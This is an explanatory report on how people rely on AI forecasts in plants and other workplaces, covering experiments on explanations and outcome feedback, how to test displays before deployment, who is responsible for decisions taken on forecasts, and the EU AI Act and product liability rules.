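People can learn when to rely on a model by seeing how its forecasts turn out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared such feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided.

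| Reduction in error after seeing the AI's prediction | No outcomes shown | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| **With general factors** | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| **With factors for that couple** | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Seeing outcomes made people move further towards the AI's predictions in both experiments, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment but not in the second. The charts had a smaller and less reliable effect on reliance than outcomes did, and no significant effect on accuracy.

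The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so simply following it more would have helped them. The experiments don't show that people learned to recognise its mistakes. When following the AI made an estimate worse, people relied on it less for the next couple of estimates, and their errors tended to increase. They seem to have overreacted to a single bad result, like planners who change a forecast because the previous one was wrong.

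Feedback may also affect whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone. Only ten told participants the outcomes. When people had explanations but no outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse). When they had both, it did 0.30 better, but the interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

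This is consistent with the idea that people need to see results before they can learn which explanations accompany bad forecasts. But it is weak evidence, because only 24 of the 370 measured effects came from people who saw both explanations and outcomes, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who would see outcomes. Ahn and colleagues did assign this randomly, and found no sign that the charts worked better when people also saw outcomes.

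Staff can learn more when the results arrive quickly and are clear. A mill could show operators the forecast, its main inputs and the measured Kappa number at the end of each shift. It should separately list the forecasts that operators acted on, since their corrections changed the outcome. Bearings fail too rarely for anyone to learn this way, so maintenance engineers would need to practice on recorded failures from many machines.

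### Showing uncertainty and past accuracy

A probability is calibrated if events that the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A calibrated probability is easier to display than an explanation and often more relevant to the user's decision, but people can misuse it too.

In the vehicle experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. They had learned that these labels meant the advice was right 90% or 60% of the time. On missions with the lower label, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the labels brought no overall benefit. This makes sense, because even advice that is right 60% of the time is better than its opposite, so someone with no other evidence should have accepted it under either label.

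*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* discusses a 2006 study in which pilots saw how confident a system was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. The pilots became less prone to automation bias, and many of them adopted a rule of always rejecting low-confidence advice. This rule helped because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. The same rule would have made decisions worse with the students' software. A displayed confidence level therefore has to be linked to the action it justifies.

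The pulp mill operators who mistook accuracy bands for process limits had a similar problem. Suppose the Kappa forecast is 34, with a 10th percentile of 32 and a 90th of 36. Instead of the band, the screen could state that Kappa has a 90% chance of ending above the limit of 32 if nobody changes the settings. This follows directly from the range and answers the operator's question. Nobody has shown that operators make better decisions with this statement, so the plant's own test should include it.

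Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer does not reliably help people judge when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites an experiment with 400 people that tested highlights on uncertain words and two other measures. All three reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after bad decisions.

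Showing people an AI's past accuracy can help them form accurate expectations of it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among possible remedies for automation bias. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people followed an AI more when they were told its accuracy was high and less when they were told it was low, although its real accuracy never changed. An outdated figure, such as one from before the last change of raw material, could therefore mislead a whole shift of workers.

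*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes from a series of experiments that people can over-rely on AI when they misjudge its competence and under-rely on it when they misjudge their own. This is a reason to show people the AI's track record alongside their own. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues) tested such a display in an experiment where 609 people ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. Most participants could accept an algorithm's recommendation or keep their own order.

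| | Orders that followed the algorithm | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| **Purpose explained** | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| **Calculation explained** | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| **Purpose and calculation explained** | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| **Algorithm's total profit beside the person's own** | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Seeing the two profits side by side clearly raised trust, but the small rise in how often people followed the algorithm could be due to chance. People who saw both the purpose and the calculation followed it significantly less often than those who saw only the recommendation. The researchers think these people believed they could do the calculation better themselves, much as Tapestry's allocators did with the readable model. Only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the algorithm.

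Some participants faced demand that varied at random between 50 and 950 loaves. Even an order in the middle of that range would miss the day's demand by 225 loaves on average, so a good recommendation looked wrong almost every day. These participants followed the algorithm less over time. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged it by its daily misses rather than its long-run profit. A planner's screen should therefore show results over many weeks instead of the latest error.

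A model with a good overall record can still do badly under some conditions. Suppose that 90% of a mill's Kappa forecasts were close enough to act on, but only 11 of the 20 made just after a change of wood. After such a change, the operator should see the 11-in-20 figure, with a warning that it is based on few cases and that the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

### A test before deployment

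Since none of these displays reliably improves decisions, a plant should compare them on its own forecasts before choosing one. It can randomly assign staff to three groups and have them work through recorded cases. The first group sees only the forecast, the second sees the forecast with its uncertainty, and the third sees the forecast with an explanation. A plant that wants to show uncertainty and an explanation together needs a fourth group that sees both.

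The cases must include forecasts that the plant knows were wrong enough to call for the wrong action. A wrong forecast counts as rejected if the person chooses a different action from the one it called for. In the vehicle experiment a quarter of the advice was wrong, which is a reasonable share to copy. The plant also needs dozens of different wrong forecasts, rather than the handful of AI errors in the Siemens experiment.

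Some wrong forecasts are bad luck. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications, one from a borrower who repays and one from a borrower who defaults. Nobody could have known to accept the model's prediction for one and reject it for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, the model or their own judgment, given what was known at the time. The plant should therefore mark in advance which wrong forecasts had a cause staff could have found, such as a stuck sensor or an unrecorded shutdown. If only half of the wrong forecasts had such a cause, an explanation that helps staff reject 30 percentage points more of that half will raise the rejection rate for all wrong forecasts by only 15 points.

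The plant then has to decide how many decisions it needs. Suppose staff now reject 60% of wrong forecasts (*p*₁) and the plant wants to detect a rise to 75% (*p*₂). It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of wrong-forecast decisions in each group is

*n* = [ 1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

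where *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 67.5%. The result is 152. If a quarter of the cases are wrong forecasts, each group has to make about 608 decisions in total.

This assumes that every decision is independent. When the same people decide repeatedly, the usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong forecasts each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's decisions. With ten wrong forecasts each and a correlation of 0.1, the plant needs 29 people per group to reach the required 289 decisions. Showing each person twenty wrong forecasts reduces this only to 23 people.

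Few control rooms have the 87 operators needed for three groups of 29. A smaller plant can have every operator use every display, in random order and with different cases for each display, and then compare each operator's results across displays. The vehicle experiment did this with its two levels of detail. It collected about 3,300 decisions on wrong advice for each level, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why it found no improvement in rejecting wrong advice. Several plants that use the same model could also pool their results.

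The plant should weigh the results by how often forecasts are wrong in normal operation and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an explanation raises rejection of wrong forecasts from 60% to 75% but lowers acceptance of right ones from 95% to 92%. If 100 of every 1,000 forecasts in normal operation are wrong, staff will reject 15 more wrong forecasts and 27 more right ones. The explanation is worth having only if acting on a wrong forecast costs at least 1.8 times as much as rejecting a right one.

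Before the test, the plant should write down the smallest improvement that would justify the explanation, measured against the uncertainty display rather than the forecast alone. It should drop the explanation if the test rules out an improvement of that size. It should also drop it if staff accept more wrong forecasts and the resulting losses outweigh the gains on correct ones. High ratings for trust or usefulness shouldn't change this decision.

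A small difference often doesn't show whether the explanation helps. If staff reject 60% of wrong forecasts with the uncertainty display and 63% with the explanation, with 152 independent decisions in each group, the explanation's true effect could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 14 points better. That rules out the 15-point gain the plant hoped for, but not a gain of 10. If 10 points would be enough, the plant can collect more decisions, and in the meantime it should use the uncertainty display, which is quicker to read. Engineers can still use the explanation to look for faults in the model, since that work gives them time to rerun a forecast and check the explanation.

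## Who answers for a decision taken on an AI forecast

Suppose software at a chemical plant forecasts that the pressure in a reactor will pass its safe limit in 20 minutes. The operator can cool the reactor, which ruins a batch worth 50,000 euros, or let it run. On Monday, the operator ignores a correct forecast, and a seal bursts and steam burns a colleague. On Thursday, another operator gets the same forecast and cools the reactor, ruining the batch. Engineers then discover that the pressure had been normal and that a faulty sensor had caused the forecast.

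Whether either operator is to blame depends on two conditions that philosophers have long set for responsibility. The person must have been free to choose between suitable alternatives (the control condition) and must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out (the knowledge condition). If someone is responsible in this sense, others can fairly ask them for a justification and blame them if it is a poor one. Legal liability, the duty to pay for damage, is different because a company can be liable even when nobody there did anything wrong.

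| | Monday: ignored a correct forecast | Thursday: followed a false forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **No control** | Only the shift manager may stop a batch, and the manager didn't answer the phone | Plant rules oblige the operator to cool the reactor after any such forecast |
| **No knowledge** | The software had raised four false alarms that week, and nothing on the screen set this one apart | Maintenance staff knew about the faulty sensor but had told nobody on the shift |
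| **Control and knowledge** | A second gauge showed the pressure rising, and the operator had time to look at it | The operator knew about the sensor and could see that the forecast depended on it |

Only the operators in the last row are clearly to blame. Monday's operator may not have looked at the second gauge, but ignorance is a poor excuse when checking was easy and part of the job. An explanation can help an operator meet the knowledge condition, as it does for Thursday's operator in the last row, but it doesn't help an operator who lacks the authority to act on it.

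### Machines whose behaviour nobody can predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be nobody who meets both conditions for a machine that learns. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

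A learning machine upsets this division because its behaviour also depends on what it has learned since it left the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day an executive waits half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, and nobody else had enough control over the lifts to be fairly blamed. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Matthias thinks good statistics don't close it, because a particular error can still happen even when 97% of lifts run close to their best performance.

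Many industrial forecasting models fit this description less well than the lifts do. Their parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains them, and somebody then decides whether to use the new version. That person controls whether the plant uses the model but can't foresee every wrong forecast, so the part of the gap that remains is a lack of knowledge.

Asking a person to approve each decision doesn't automatically close the responsibility gap either. Matthias points out that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or that works too fast for them. In another of the paper's examples, software diagnoses lung cancer in places that need it because they have no experienced pathologist, so no expert is available to check each diagnosis.

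### Reasons as a condition of responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person should still make the final decision in many cases, and that this person needs the system's reasons in order to answer for it. Their argument has four steps:

1. When an AI system contributes to a serious wrong, there should be someone to hold responsible. People decide more carefully when others can blame them, and the victim deserves someone who will own up and make amends.
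2. The person who makes the final decision is the clearest candidate, because developers and buyers often could not have foreseen the particular error.
3. People are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing.
4. Without the system's reasons, the person making the decision is often not in that position.

In the third step, responsibility depends on how one describes the action. In the paper's main example, a hiring manager, Herbert, follows a system's recommendation to reject an applicant, April. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. He does not know that the system marked her down for being a Black woman, and he has good grounds to think the system is sound. He is therefore responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Similarly, Monday's operator knows that the reactor is still running but may not know that this is letting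 the pressure build up.

The fourth step is strongest when the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among the top three applicants and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma. The recommendation is pointless if the person and the system agree, but if they disagree and the person's own reasons are not conclusive, the person can't decide responsibly without knowing the system's reasons.

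The reactor operator could face the same problem. Suppose the operator expects the pressure to fall because a feed valve closed ten minutes ago. The software may have missed the valve closing, or the operator may have missed a drop in the flow of cooling water. If the screen shows that the forecast depends mainly on the cooling water, the operator can check the flow.

Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the information that actually led to the output, even if that information is false. If a broken flow meter leads the software to base its forecast on a drop in cooling water flow, the explanation should report that drop as the reason, because the operator needs to find the error. The explanation can leave out minor factors, but it must not make any up. An unfaithful explanation would not help the operator answer for the decision, and could make it harder, because the operator would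 be weighing reasons that played no part in the forecast.

Both halves of the dilemma are too strong. Agreement can be useful, because two independent signs of trouble are much better evidence than one. And a person who can't tell whether the forecast is right may still have a good reason to choose one option. If letting the pressure pass the limit costs 2 million euros on average and cooling the reactor costs 50,000 euros, cooling is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2.5%. An operator who knows that 60% of such forecasts have come true can easily justify cooling the reactor without an explanation of the forecast.

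Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, but note that one can be hard to establish for tasks like hiring. This concession matters more for plants than for Herbert because plants can check many of their forecasts against later measurements. The argument for reasons still largely holds where the record is short or no longer applies, or where both choices are dangerous. For example, it is not safe to shut down a hospital's power supply by default when a forecast is doubtful.

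The researchers also accept that a fully automatic system is sometimes better, even if nobody is then responsible for its individual errors. They mean situations with too little time to hand control to a person, such as an emergency in a self-driving car. A familiar industrial example is a relief valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high.

### The people who chose, tested and installed the model

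Responsibility could instead rest with the manager who bought the software, the engineers who tested it and the supplier. They had weeks rather than minutes to decide, and they could demand error rates and refuse to install the model. Baum and colleagues give three reasons why these people often cannot be held responsible. So many people contribute that it is hard to single one out, none of them could foresee the specific error, and they may have done nothing wrong if they chose the best system available.

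When it is hard to tell who answers for a decision in a plant, the company is partly at fault, because it can name one person to approve each model version and another to decide which forecasts operators may act on. If it has named nobody, the senior managers who left the matter open are the natural people to answer for the decision.

Despite the objection about foresight, the company's managers are responsible for how the plant copes with false forecasts. Nobody could have predicted Thursday's, but anyone who works with sensors knows that they fail. If tests showed that one warning in 20 was false, the company knew to expect false warnings and could have fitted a second sensor or written a rule for checking the first. This also answers Matthias's point about statistics, because the people who install a model can use its error rate to prepare for errors, even if they can't use it to prevent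 a particular one.

If the company chose the best model, tested it properly and prepared for its errors, nobody may be to blame for the errors that remain. Baum and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because a victim of discrimination should be able to confront someone. An injured worker may also want someone to confront, but the worker can be compensated and the reactor repaired even if no individual is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through insurance and taxes.

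The operator and the company can therefore both be responsible, for different things. The company is responsible for putting the model into use, for the checks around it, and for the time and authority it gives the operator. The operator is responsible for the judgement left to them. Reasons for an individual forecast mainly concern the operator's responsibility, and a company doesn't meet its own just by supplying them. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since they present an informed person in the loop as a good way to ensure responsibility, but not the only one.

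### How an explanation can shift blame to the operator

After an accident involving an automated system, people tend to blame the operator, even one who had only limited control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology instead.

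One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Yet two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline, and the presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

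Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to treating them as the full explanation when other people had designed the displays and neglected the maintenance.

In the 1980s, the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while the screen showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons why the reaction differed from the one to Three Mile Island. The overdoses became public only after long inquiries, and the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information to fix it.

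Elish was writing about accidents, but the comparison suggests a risk in explaining AI forecasts. An explanation can move an operator from the technicians' position to that of the Three Mile Island crew, with enough information to be blamed but too little to act well. Suppose on Monday the screen listed 12 sensors beside the pressure forecast, with cooling water at the top. The operator, busy with a failed pump, looked at the list for eight seconds. The log records that the software displayed the explanation, so the company can argue that the operator knew about the cooling water.

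Aviation has a similar loophole. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

A plant can use a rehearsal to find out whether its explanations inform operators. If operators need six minutes to read the list, check the named sensor and decide, a warning that arrives three minutes ahead leaves them too little time to use the explanation. They also need a way to check the sensor from where they are, and permission to act on what they find.

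### Giving the AI the responsibility

Explanations may also affect whom users themselves hold responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 200 people. Each person judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. A chart of SHAP values showed 102 participants how the car's features had influenced the AI, while the other 98 saw only the answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

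On average, each person changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and a right answer to a wrong one about once. Across all 2,400 judgements, people made roughly 120 corrections and 199 new errors, so consulting the AI lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also rated it more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings for competence and responsibility were both associated with more bad switches. Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, however, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer bad switches. On a standardised scale, the links through competence and responsibility added up to 0.43 and the direct link was −0.26, so the net association between transparency and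 bad switches was 0.17. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people more critical and more complacent at once. None of the three ratings had a significant direct link with good switches.

This evidence about responsibility is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that explanations caused the mistakes. The researchers randomised only whether people saw the chart. The published correlations imply that people with the chart made an average of about 0.3 more bad switches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chart's links with trust and attributed responsibility were about as weak. People also gave their ratings after making their decisions. Someone who had adopted the AI's answer several times could reasonably agree that the outcome was largely due to the AI, so the switching may explain the rating and not the reverse. The decisions also had no real consequences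 for participants' jobs, their colleagues or a reactor.

Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards, which they did not test. Users could record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, and give a reason if they change it. The screen could remind them that "final decision authority remains with you". This reminder might make operators more careful, but it would also help a company that wanted to blame them later. Elish's history of aviation shows that such wording achieves little on its own. US rules have made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft for decades, while automation has taken over more of the flying.

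### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on companies, not on individual operators. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it at work. Most duties concerning explanations apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

An industrial AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, all of which are listed in Annex III. The Act's recitals give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. It can also be a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a lift or pressure equipment, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

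Most forecasts in factories and supply chains probably fall outside both groups. A demand forecast is not a safety component, and neither is a forecast of the Kappa number in a pulp mill. The grid is critical infrastructure, but a load forecast would be high-risk only if it also served a safety function. The reactor software is harder to classify. It might count as high-risk if the supplier built it into the pressure equipment as a safety component, but probably not if it only gives advice on a separate screen. These classifications are inferences from the Act's 2024 text. The 2026 amendments clarify its scope, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case, so a company with a borderline system needs to check the amended wording.

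The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists critical infrastructure among the systems affected. For AI embedded in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26.

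| Article | What it requires, as adopted in 2024 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **13** | Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its means of explaining outputs | Whether every forecast needs an explanation, and of what kind |
| **14** | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system | How to show that people really do catch its errors |
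| **26** | Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Whether operators must record the reasons for their decisions |
| **86** | People whom certain high-risk decisions harm can demand an explanation of the AI's role | Nothing for critical infrastructure, which it excludes |

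The claim that Article 13 obliges a supplier to show Shapley values with each forecast is therefore a doubtful inference. A supplier might comply by providing clear instructions, error rates and a way to interpret the output. It is just as doubtful that showing them would satisfy Article 14, which concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias or improve decisions. They also cite legal scholars who think the Act doesn't deal adequately with automation bias in joint decisions by people and AI.

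Article 26 comes closest to addressing Elish's concern, because it requires the deployer to give the overseer authority as well as training. A company that showed its operators an explanation but forbade them to stop a batch would have trouble complying.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It would not help the operators in either story, because it does not cover the person who makes the decision. It also excludes critical infrastructure, so if a grid company cut off a household because of a high-risk system's forecast, the household could not use Article 86 to find out why.

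Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. This duty already applies, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. It would be sensible to teach operators that a sensor ranked high in a forecast's explanation need not be the cause of a problem, but the law doesn't prescribe this.

### Who pays for the damage

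The EU's new Product Liability Directive affects who pays when a defective product hurts someone. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

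This could be nearly impossible with an opaque model, but the directive makes it easier in two ways. Suppose newly installed software forecasts normal pressure, the reactor bursts and a worker suffers burns. If the worker presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. It can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form people can understand.

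The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

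The directive limits how far a manufacturer can avoid liability by blaming the operator. If a defect and an operator's mistake together injured the worker, the manufacturer still owes the worker full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of that from others. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for damage to property used solely for business, so the plant that lost a batch on Thursday would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. Claims that the plant was careless depend largely on national law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on fault-based liability for AI.

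The directive does not require manufacturers to explain individual forecasts, but either side could use a stored explanation as evidence. If it listed a sensor the plant knew was faulty, the manufacturer would use it to argue that the plant had caused the accident. If it listed only working sensors, it would support the worker's claim that the software was at fault.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

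In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance creates no legal duties. In it, the agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified in a plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

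The agencies treat people as responsible for safety even when AI contributes to a decision, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. This matters for the control condition because an operator who hasn't run the reactor by hand for two years may have permission to override the software but be unable to do it safely.

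A company could reasonably infer from this guidance that it should ask suppliers how their models reach their outputs. But the guidance does not support treating an on-screen explanation as human oversight or as a substitute for a relief valve.

### What a decision record should hold

Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive prescribes a record of what the operator saw and why they acted as they did. The case for keeping one is practical. Without it, nobody can later tell whether the operator met the knowledge condition, and the simplest account of the accident will be that the operator ignored a warning. For Monday's decision, the record could look like this:

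| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | At 14:02, a 60% chance that pressure passes the limit by 14:22 | How strong the warning was |
| **Explanation shown** | Cooling water flow first of 12 sensors, on screen for eight seconds | What the operator could have learned from it |
| **Model version and inputs** | Version 4.2, with all sensor readings up to 14:00 | Whether engineers can reproduce the forecast and test the explanation |
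| **Action** | Settings unchanged at 14:05 | What the operator did, and when |
| **Reason for the override** | "Feed valve closed at 13:52, so pressure should fall" | What the operator knew that the model might not have |
| **Circumstances** | Pump failure in progress, three other alarms, shift manager not reachable | Whether the operator had the time and authority to do anything else |

Software can fill in every part of the record except the operator's reason and some of the circumstances. It should save the explanation exactly as it appeared on the screen. In an emergency, the operator can add the reason afterwards, as long as the record shows when they wrote it, because people who already know the outcome tend to remember their reasons differently.

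The AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, but that may be too short. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation can last ten years from when the product reached the market. A plant that deletes its records after six months could lose the evidence that its operator acted sensibly.

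Keeping a record can also change the decisions operators make. If they have to write a reason only when they override a forecast, following it becomes easier, and nobody questions it. Thursday's operator would have had nothing to write. A plant can avoid this by asking for a reason whenever a decision is expensive or dangerous, whether the operator follows the forecast or overrides it. The plant would learn more about its false alarms from an entry such as "Followed the forecast, second gauge not checked" than from a blank field.
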